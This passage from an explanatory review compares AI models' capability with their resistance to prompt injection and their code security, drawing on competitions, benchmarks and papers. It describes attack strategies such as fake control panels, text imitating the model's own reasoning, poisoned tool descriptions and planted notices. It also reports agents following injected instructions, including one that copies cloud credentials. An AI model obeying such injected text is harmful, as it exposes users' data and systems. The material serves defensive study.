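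The two measures differ mainly when a model falls for an attack but fails to carry it out. Nguyen and colleagues read cases that the judge counted as hijackings but the checks didn't, and in most of them the agent had started on the attacker's goal without achieving it. The checks therefore make a weak model look somewhat more secure because it is incompetent, as in the early tests. They can also count ordinary work as an attack when it matches the pattern they look for, which may inflate the hijacking rates of models that get more done. Still, for someone whose private key is at risk, whether the agent uploads it matters more than whether it starts to.

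Results also depend on the software through which a model acts. Nguyen and colleagues retried 456 successful attacks on the same models, this time running in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed in the original setting too, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks often fail when repeated on the same model in the same setting.

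### When competence helps the attacker

Korgul and colleagues tested six models on copies of popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. They made the attacker's goal as easy as possible, so weak models should be less likely to avoid an attack merely because they can't carry it out.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
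|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

The two best agents had low attack success rates, which Korgul and colleagues take as a sign that robustness goes with staying on task. But Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest rate despite failing most of its ordinary tasks. An agent that can't navigate a website may never click the attacker's button. The correlation between ordinary task success and attack success is −0.02 across all six models and −0.73 without Llama 4 Maverick. Six models are too few to settle the question, but the difference shows how one weak model can hide a link among the others.

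More capable models were easier to attack in a study of agents that work in teams. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) simulated five teams, including a travel agency and a small software company. The researchers secretly told one agent to get its teammates to do something harmful, such as sending an unauthorised message, while appearing to do its normal job. The attack worked 81.7% of the time on a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 67.6% of the time on a version with 8 billion. It worked 75.5% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 62.4% of the time on the smaller GPT-4o mini. The study found a clear trend in which models that produced better work were more vulnerable.

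The attacking agent ran on the same model as its victims, though. A more capable model may have been better at persuading its teammates, and not only easier to persuade. Two other attacks in the study help to separate these explanations because they used fixed text, which doesn't get more persuasive when the model improves:

| Attack | Llama, 8 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate works for the attacker | 67.6% | 81.7% |
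| Fixed text added to the user's request | 52.0% | 64.1% |
| Fixed text in the output of a tool | 27.5% | 30.9% |

The larger model was still easier to attack when the text was fixed, so better persuasion can't be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank to about three points when the text was in a tool's output, the only one of the three tests that resembles ordinary indirect injection. That test also left out one of the five teams, which had no tools.

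Attacks worked least often overall in the main test on Qwen3, a model trained to reason step by step (40.1% of the time), and Nöther and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning helps a model resist manipulation. But attacks on Qwen3 worked 13.0% of the time in a debating team and 94.6% of the time in the travel agency, where it was the easiest model to attack.

### Injections on real web pages

Small models do worst against the kind of injection already on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Many came from website owners who wanted to confuse or detect AI systems that copy their pages, while others tried to promote a product or a person. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing 100 of these injections,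 presenting each page in four formats.

Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for medium models, 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for models that can't be downloaded. Small models also failed more often to produce a usable answer, mostly because the page was too long for them. Excluding those failures raises their rate to 5.0%, so the first figures slightly understate the gap.

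The format of the page also mattered. When software had stripped a page down to plain text, small models followed the instruction 8.0% of the time and the other groups 2.4% to 3.4%. Most of the injections were in parts of the page that visitors can't see, such as comments in the code, and plain text removes the clues that they were hidden. More capable models seemed to make better use of those clues. The models that weren't available for download pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six cases, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

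Beyond the smallest models, the ranking doesn't follow size, since medium models did better than large ones. These attacks are also much cruder than those in the competitions. About 99% of the injections tried to override the model's instructions outright, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues used the text as they found it, whereas competitors could rewrite a failed attack and try again. Capability may therefore help most against attackers who don't adapt. The test also involved only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often a model with access to tools would take a harmful action.

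### Differences between developers

Within some families of models, capability and robustness rise together. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Only Haiku could reason before answering, so if reasoning helps a model resist attacks, the gap would have been wider in a test on equal terms. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier.

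The differences between companies were larger. Haiku, the least robust of the Claude models, had an attack success rate less than a sixth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how it was trained matter more than its capability. That fits the results of the 2025 competition, where OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had similar weaknesses to GPT-4o despite being far larger.

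The longer jobs in INFUSE show that the order within a family can also run the other way, as it did for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano. Among models that anyone can download, the larger version was harder to hijack in two families and easier in a third:

- Llama: 29.9% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 22.0% for the one with 8 billion.
- Gemma: 18.7% with 12 billion and 13.8% with 27 billion.
- Qwen: 10.4% with 4 billion, 20.9% with 14 billion and 25.7% with 32 billion.

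The smallest Qwen model belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so better training may explain its low hijacking rate. But the other two are from the same generation, and the larger one was still slightly easier to hijack.

If the more capable models in a family are also more robust, their capability could be the reason. The pattern would be just as expected if the company did more security work on its best models, or improved its security training from one release to the next. Comparing models from one company doesn't remove these differences, though it removes many others.

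### Attacks that work on several models

To test whether attacks that work on one model transfer to others, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 competing models and two that hadn't taken part. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

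Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 2025 competition, and so did Korgul and colleagues on their copies of popular websites. In Korgul's study, attacks that had worked on GPT-5, the most robust of the six models, worked on the others 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least robust.

Attacks that work on Opus are more likely to work on other models than attacks that work on Qwen, which suggests that models share many of the same weaknesses and that the more robust ones have fewer of them. One template from the 2026 competition worked, with only small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI suggests that attacks like this one exploit something common to the way models follow instructions. The competition may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, though, because participants could adapt an attack that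 worked on one model for the next.

The pattern lets us roughly rank models by robustness, but this ranking doesn't match their ranking by capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models in the competition, yet 45% of the collected attacks worked on it. The rate was 30% for Kimi K2, which has about the same GPQA score as Gemini, and 2.5% for Opus.

Only 16% of the attacks hijacked Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two models that hadn't taken part. It was probably harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the comparison overstates the difference because the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

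Transfer also helps attackers who don't know which model a company uses. They can develop an attack on the most robust model available, and it will have a good chance of working on the others.

### The newest models

Some of the models released in late 2026 are much harder to hijack than their predecessors. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, covers 22 models, including several of the newest. It gives models realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks based on ones that the company's researchers have discovered. The attacker may try, for example, to steal data or install ransomware. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (4.3%), GPT-6 Astra (7.6%), and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 (10.0% each). Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%.

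For most developers, the later model did better:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

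Each model in the table has a margin of error of about 4 to 7 percentage points, so the small differences for Alibaba and Z.ai may be due to chance. The large falls for OpenAI, Meta and xAI and the rise for Moonshot are not due to chance.

This is the best evidence so far that capability and robustness are correlated, since the five models that PromptArmor labels as frontier models all rank in the top six. But capability alone doesn't easily explain the size of the changes. Attack success on Grok fell by almost two-thirds between versions 4.5 and 4.7, while Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than the older Opus 5. A company's newest model usually benefits from both its latest security work and its latest capability advances, and a ranking like this can't separate their effects.

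Anthropic's own tests of its Claude models also show progress, though not on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It describes this model as the company's most capable at the time and its most robust on an outside test of indirect injection. But the model accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An earlier model, Mythos 5, had set a record on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan, but Anthropic reported that it scored between two of the company's other models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of safety in coding and computer use.

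A single model's robustness can also vary more between settings than most models differ from one another. According to VentureBeat's report on results Anthropic published in February 2026, all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

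## Do models that write better code also write safer code?

On average, they do. Newer language models write working, secure code more often than older ones did. But every model family researchers have followed still writes many programs that work but are insecure, and some new models make security mistakes that their predecessors had stopped making.

Generated code is a useful middle case between ordinary software and hijacked agents because researchers can measure competence and security on the same program. They can run the program on ordinary input to see whether it works, then attack it to see whether it is secure.

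Until recently, most studies of secure code generation measured security and functionality separately, on different sets of tasks, as Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) point out. That can be misleading, because a program that does nothing will pass most security tests.

### One program, two tests

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that models asked for a function that logs users' messages typically copy each message into the log unchanged, with a line of Python such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`.

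A functional test sends the message "Hello, World!" and checks that it appears in the log in the right format. The function passes. A security test sends a message containing a line break, followed by text that imitates another entry. The log might then look like this:

```
[12:00] Received: Hello
[12:01] Received: Backup completed
```

The user sent one message, but the log has two entries, and nothing distinguishes the forged entry from a real one. The function therefore fails the security test. This weakness is called log injection, and an attacker could use it to cover up a break-in. Removing line breaks from the message would fix it, and the function would still pass the functional test.

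Code can also be secure but not work. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to store users' settings in a header, the block of information a web server sends ahead of a page. All five of the model's first attempts worked but let an attacker add extra header lines. When the researchers gave the model descriptions of relevant weaknesses, four of its five attempts checked the settings so strictly that they rejected legitimate ones, such as a list of two languages.

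### The functionality-security gap

The functionality-security gap is the percentage of a model's programs that pass functional tests minus the percentage that pass both functional and security tests. If 90% of the programs work and 65% both work and are secure, the gap is 25 percentage points, and 25 of every 90 working programs (28%) are insecure.

These rates depend on how many attempts the model gets. Researchers write func@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task works, and func-sec@k for the chance that at least one works and is secure. They average both over all tasks, and then:

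gap@k = func@k − func-sec@k

To estimate each rate, they generate n programs for a task and count the number, c, that pass. The chance that at least one of k programs drawn at random from the n passes is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, the chance is 30% for one program and 1 − 21/45 ≈ 53% for two.

The gap after one attempt matters most to a developer who accepts the first answer. If a gap remains after 50 attempts, there are tasks the model can solve but almost never solves securely.

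### How the gap has changed

The two main studies of how the gap changes over time both use *CWEval* (2025), a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages that covers 31 types of weakness. Each task involves something risky, such as writing a user's input to a log, but neither study's instructions mention security.

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with 10 programs per task. These are their results for the gap after 10 attempts, in percentage points:

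| Family | Oldest and newest version | Change in gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | −21.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3.5, 4.5 | −12.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama | Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout | −1.9 | 25.2 |

The change for Llama could easily be due to chance. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points, but that is roughly how much each family improved between its first and second versions alone. Over all four versions, GPT's gap shrank by about two-thirds. The paper's title is therefore too pessimistic about GPT and Claude.

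Santos de Moura and colleagues extended this work to 32 models from seven families. Google's and OpenAI's families are proprietary, and the other five are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the models. They generated 100 programs per task with each model, or 380,800 in total, and tracked three successive versions of each family's flagship model. The table shows how the gap changed from the first version, in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that could be due to chance.

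| Family | Middle version, 1 attempt | Newest version, 1 attempt | Newest version, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | (−1.1) | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | (+1.0) | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | (+0.5) | −5.0 | (−3.3) |
| Z.ai | (−1.4) | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | (+0.5) | −3.7 | no clear change |
| Google | −6.5 | (−2.7) | −10.7 |

By its newest version, every family had narrowed the gap after either 1 attempt or 50, but none had closed it. Among the newest flagships, the gap after one attempt ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap did not narrow with every version. OpenAI made all of its gains with GPT-5, and its gap then widened by about 3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. After 50 attempts, the middle versions of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had gaps 4 to 7 points wider than their first versions.

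Llama's lack of progress was not typical of open-weight models. The gap after 50 attempts shrank about as much for DeepSeek as for OpenAI, and Google's newest flagship had a wider gap than some open-weight models.

*CWEval* is older than most of these models, so some of them may have seen its tasks in training. That could inflate the measured improvement, but it wouldn't explain the remaining gap.

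### More secure code with the same gap

Google's results show that the gap can persist while security improves. With one attempt per task, 69% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs worked, and about 38% both worked and were secure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, those shares were 94% and 66%. The gap narrowed only slightly, from about 31 points to 28, but the increase in programs that both worked and were secure was the largest of any model family.

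The gap equals the share of programs that work multiplied by the share of working programs that are insecure. For Google, the insecure share of working programs fell from about 44% to 30%. The newer model's working code is therefore safer, but many more of its programs work, so the number that work and are insecure stayed nearly the same.

Google's share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 38% to 66%. About half of that gain came from greater competence, because a program has to work to be counted. If 44% of working programs had still been insecure, the share would have risen to 52% just because more programs worked. The rest of the gain came from better security, as a smaller fraction of working programs were insecure.

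A small gap can also mean that a model is bad at writing code. If its code works only 20% of the time, its gap can't exceed 20 points. GLM 4.7 Flash has almost the same gap as the much larger GLM 4.7, but only because fewer of its programs work and fewer are secure. Weak agents can look hard to hijack for much the same reason.

DeepSeek's two newest models are a better test, because they are almost equally good at writing code that works. The gap is 6 points wider for the smaller model, V4 Flash, than for V4 Pro. Santos de Moura and colleagues made 22 comparisons between a flagship and a smaller model from the same family, and nine showed a difference too large to put down to chance. The smaller model had the wider gap in eight of the nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap after one attempt was 5 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

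Al Mamun and Uddin used *CWEval* to test four other open-weight models and found a similar level of insecurity. With ordinary instructions, 29.2% of the working programs failed the security tests.

### Mistakes that persist and mistakes that return

Almost every model still makes the log injection mistake nearly every time. The same is true of the header weakness in Al Mamun and Uddin's example, although GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues argue that these failures don't come from a lack of ability, since the secure version needs only one extra step, removing line breaks.

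Other mistakes have become much rarer. In cross-site scripting, a website includes a user's text in a page without cleaning it, which lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers. In tests by Cannavale and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet left this weakness in all of their working programs for the relevant tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet left it in none of theirs.

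The newer two of these models did worse than the older two on out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be using and may expose secret data. None of the older models' working programs for the relevant tasks had this flaw, but all of the newer models' programs did. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to newer models attempting more sophisticated low-level code. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that OpenAI's newest models did worse on this weakness than its first ones.

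Another regression affected the flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. When a task involved searching for a piece of text, older models wrote code that looked for exactly what the user had typed. The newest models' code treated the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different pieces of text. This makes the search more flexible, but an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can choose a combination that takes so long to check that it ties up the computer.

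Results for individual weaknesses are less reliable than the overall gap, because several weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks. A jump from 0% to 100% may reflect how a model handles a single problem.

The programming language also makes a large difference. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which algorithm to accept before it checks a signature, so almost every program did so. But in tasks that involved loading structured data from a file, 80% of working Python programs across the 32 models were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones, because the JavaScript library is safe by default. A safe default can therefore prevent a mistake even when a weak model writes the code.

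### Larger programs

*CWEval* tests single functions, whereas *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models write complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. When the benchmark came out, exploits succeeded against about half of the working backends, averaged across models. Even for the best model, 62% of the solutions either didn't work or were insecure.

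Later models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports that on the *BaxBench* leaderboard in October 2026, 86.2% of the backends by Claude Opus 4.5 worked, and 56.1% worked and were secure. About 35% of the working backends were therefore insecure. Opus 4.5 is no longer one of the newest models, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

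Results are much worse when agents change existing projects. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* covers 21 combinations of a model and a coding tool. In April 2026, the highest functional score was 84.9% and the highest security score was 24.0%. The security company's results for GPT-5.5 show how far the two can diverge:

| Coding tool | Functional score | Security score |
|---|---|---|
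| Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% |

With the same model, switching from Codex to Cursor raised the functional score by 22 points but the security score by less than 2.

Veracode, another security company, has reported that security isn't improving. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that models wrote secure code in only 55% of tasks, while more than 95% of their code had correct syntax, which is much easier to achieve than working code. But the 55% is an average over more than 150 models, and it can stay flat while the best models improve. In Veracode's later report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 68% while more than half of the models scored 50% to 53%. Another limitation is that Veracode scans code for known flaws instead of attacking the running program.

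### What happens when someone mentions security

A model may write insecure code because it can't do better, or because nobody told it that security mattered. Farinha argues that most benchmarks mix up these two kinds of failure. The *BaxBench* results for Claude Opus 4.5 help to separate them, because the model did the same tasks with three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
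|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| General reminder to follow good security practice | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| Warning about the specific weaknesses in the test | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

A general reminder prevented more than a third of the insecure programs, so Opus 4.5 often could have written secure code without the reminder but didn't. But even when the instructions named the weaknesses to avoid, which is more help than a developer could normally give, 15% of its working programs were still insecure.

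The effect can be much larger in specialised work. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When the prompt didn't mention security, 76.3% of the model's designs worked but only 8.2% passed all the tests. Naming the weakness in the prompt raised the share that passed all the tests to 46.9%, but lowered the share that worked to 56.9%.

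Part of this loss of functionality may come from the tests. Farinha built a tool that gives a model a list of security requirements, and tried it on 28 *BaxBench* tasks. The number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, while the number that were also secure rose only from 17 to 18. Six programs stopped working, four of them only because the new code was stricter than the test allowed. One, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, and the test used "pass1". Farinha was evaluating his own tool on a small sample, but the example shows that a program can fail a functional test because it is secure.

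More elaborate help can raise both functional and security scores. Al Mamun and Uddin's system finds descriptions of weaknesses relevant to the task, writes functional and security tests before the model writes any code, and has the model repair whatever fails. With this help, 92.1% of the programs that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for *CWEval* both worked and were secure.

### Copying flaws from existing code

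Programmers usually want new code to match the rest of a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested what happens when the rest of the project is insecure. They took real C and C++ projects, removed a piece of code where there had once been a memory vulnerability, and asked an agent to fill it in. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety checks and one where most of those checks were missing.

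All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. The share of programs that compiled and resisted a known attack fell by 35 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the task was the same in both versions, the model's general competence can't explain the difference.

The effect was smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. Sun and colleagues also asked three of the models to write new web applications in a folder that already held unrelated ones. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

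Instructions to match the project's style made the agents copy more flaws. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code helped in the C and C++ projects, as did a general reminder about security. Neither removed the difference for any model.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability they had copied 69.9% of the time. When asked why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Models' explanations of their own choices may be unreliable, but these fit the experimental finding that changing the surrounding code changed what the agents wrote.

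## Why can skill and resistance to attack come apart?

The agents that copied flaws from existing code could usually find those flaws when someone asked them to look. They had the skill to write secure code but didn't see it as part of the job. There are several other reasons why greater skill may not bring greater security, and most apply to both ordinary software and language models. Skill does improve security in a few ways, which helps explain why the correlations in both fields are weak but mostly in the expected direction.

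### Inputs that an attacker chooses

General competence is a system's average performance on the inputs it receives in normal use. If the system fails on input x with probability f(x), and people send x with probability D(x), the average failure rate is the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all inputs. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so security depends on the largest value of f(x) among the inputs the attacker can send.

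A program's average failure rate can be almost unrelated to its worst-case failure rate. Suppose a program fails on 1,000 of a trillion equally common inputs and handles the rest correctly. Its average failure rate is one in a billion, but an attacker who knows one of the bad inputs can make it fail every time. If developers fixed 999 of them, the average failure rate would fall a thousandfold. The last bad input would be harder to find, but an attacker who found it could still make the program fail every time.

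Shin and Williams point out that people run into ordinary faults by using software, whereas attackers go looking for vulnerabilities. Developers fix the failures that users report, so the remaining flaws are more likely to involve inputs that no ordinary user would send.

Injected text can be just as unlike ordinary input. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in the 2026 competition into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, writing text that looked like the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. The template that worked in 21 scenarios combined a claim that the model was in a simulation with a fake control panel. Real inboxes rarely contain either kind of text, so a model could summarise millions of emails without anyone learning how it would respond to these attacks.

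### Repeated attempts

Attackers can keep trying, and they need only one success. If each try independently works with probability p, the probability that at least one of k tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest attack success rates in the 2026 competition.

| Independent tries | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% per try) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% per try) |
|---|---|---|
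| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | about 100% |

An attacker is 17 times as likely to succeed against Gemini as against Opus in one try, but only about two and a half times as likely within 100 tries. Opus's robustness is still valuable because an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance against it, compared with 8 against Gemini, and more tries take more resources and are easier to notice.

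Real attack success rates can converge in the same way. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on a subset of attacks from the 2025 competition, success rates ranged from 20% to 60% after one query and were close to 100% after 100 queries.

But real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that a single "very strong" attack had a 4.7% success rate against Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%.

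The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of that chance over all the requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests hardly ever worked and, after many attempts, accounted for most of the remaining chance of failure. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers eventually succeeded on every request, and its average success rate rose faster than the other models'.

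Three invented models, each facing the same 50 scenarios, show how much the spread matters:

| How often attacks work | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the time in every scenario | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5% of the time in five scenarios, never in the rest | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| 50% of the time in one scenario, never in the rest | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The model with the worst result on one try has the best result on 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two methods of attacking GPT-4.1 mini, in which one method worked less often on the first try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

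Feng and colleagues assume that an attacker's chance of success varies across targets according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of targets not yet breached after N tries is then roughly C × N^(−α), where C is a constant and α is smaller when more targets are nearly immune. If α is 0.5, for example, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the number of unbreached targets. From 100 tries per target, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Both studies concern direct requests for harmful content, but the same mathematics applies to injections.

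These calculations also assume that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models sped up between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempt, possibly because participants were reusing a good strategy. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who has found such an attack therefore has better odds than one in 200. Attacks on ordinary software are even easier to reuse, since an exploit that works on one copy of a program will often work on every identical copy.

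Repeated attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts when the attacker learns from earlier attempts, and less often when the attempts are nearly identical or the target is very hard. The success rate after 100 tries therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues.

### Functions that nobody asked for

Some vulnerabilities, like the file-sharing program's open permissions, are extra functions that ordinary tests don't look for. Shin and Williams give the example of an error message that reveals more than necessary about a system's inner workings. It would pass an ordinary test because it tells the user what went wrong, and a developer may even find the extra detail useful. A skilled programmer can meet every requirement and still leave an opening, because the requirements are a finite list of what the program must do, and nobody can list everything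 it must not do.

An agent can also do its assigned task and follow an attacker's instructions in the same run. Nguyen and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o mini had to remove insecure cryptography from a Python project. The output of its first command included a planted notice with instructions to verify some cloud credentials, supposedly for an access review that had to come first. The agent read the credentials, copied them into another file and then returned to the cryptography task. A test of the cryptography alone would not have revealed that the agent had copied the credentials.

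Ordinary tests were just as uninformative about GPT-5's resistance to attack. Its work passed the test scripts for the user's task in 62.5% of ordinary runs and 61.7% of runs under attack, but in the runs under attack it often did what the attacker wanted as well.

### Following instructions well

Sometimes an attack relies on the same skill that makes a system useful. Running untrusted JavaScript faster or more completely doesn't make a browser better at confining a malicious script, so engineers have to build the confinement separately.

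Language models have a more basic version of this problem, because they receive trusted and untrusted text through the same channel. Database software can keep instructions and data separate, but a model has to infer from the text itself which instructions to follow.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads. If a project's setup notes list a package to install first, an agent that skips that step will fail at the job. Attackers can imitate such notes. GPT-5 treated injected instructions as a necessary part of the job, which would have been correct if the instructions had been real.

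Attack success in the same tests ranged from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical-writing task. Nguyen and colleagues examined five tasks where attacks often worked, and in all five the agent had to read surrounding material and explore before acting. That fits the explanation, but they chose these tasks because attacks had worked and did not compare them with other tasks. Tasks where attacks rarely worked may have shared those features.

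*When the Manual Lies* (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument. It tested attacks hidden in the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools, which a careful agent has good reason to read closely. The five most capable models carried out the attacker's instructions in over 89% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in nearly all. Attacks worked 95.2% of the time when they came through a tool the agent already trusted and 82.8% when they came through a new one. The paper calls this a "Paradox of Capability", in which a model's diligence makes it vulnerable.

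The models in that study are now old, and ability may explain the result better than diligence does. More capable models may be no more willing to follow an attacker's instructions, but better able to carry them out. If ability were the main cause, better agents should start on the attacker's task about as often as weaker ones and finish it more often, whereas if diligence were the main cause, they should start on it more often. The results from Nguyen and colleagues fit the ability explanation better, because agents that completed more ordinary tasks were hardly more likely to start on the attacker's task but tended to finish it more often.

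### Weakness that looks like security

Weak agents can look hard to hijack, as in the early tests, because the attack success rate is the chance of falling for the attack multiplied by the chance of finishing the attacker's task after that. In this invented example, the more robust-looking agent is twice as easy to fool:

| | Falls for the attack | Finishes the attacker's task after falling for it | Attack success rate |
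|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Capable agent | 30% | 90% | 27% |

A test that reports only whether an attack succeeded can't distinguish good judgement from incompetence. *When the Manual Lies* found that smaller models such as Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because they couldn't follow the several steps an attack required.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm separates skill from resistance more clearly. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three recent OpenAI models control of the arm. Some of the 36 tasks were harmful requests, and others were innocent requests that would be dangerous in the circumstances, such as turning on a cooker with an empty pot on it. The rest contained injected instructions. Human reviewers recorded whether the model caused the harm, refused (or asked for confirmation), or tried and failed. No model refused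 or asked for confirmation in any recorded run, so every run that ended safely did so because the model failed to carry out the task.

Under those conditions, a better model can only do more harm. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72% of tasks with little reasoning and 94% with a lot. The increase came from the harmful and unwittingly dangerous requests. Injections worked in 9 or 10 of the 11 relevant tasks for every model and setting, so extra reasoning made little difference there, though 11 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

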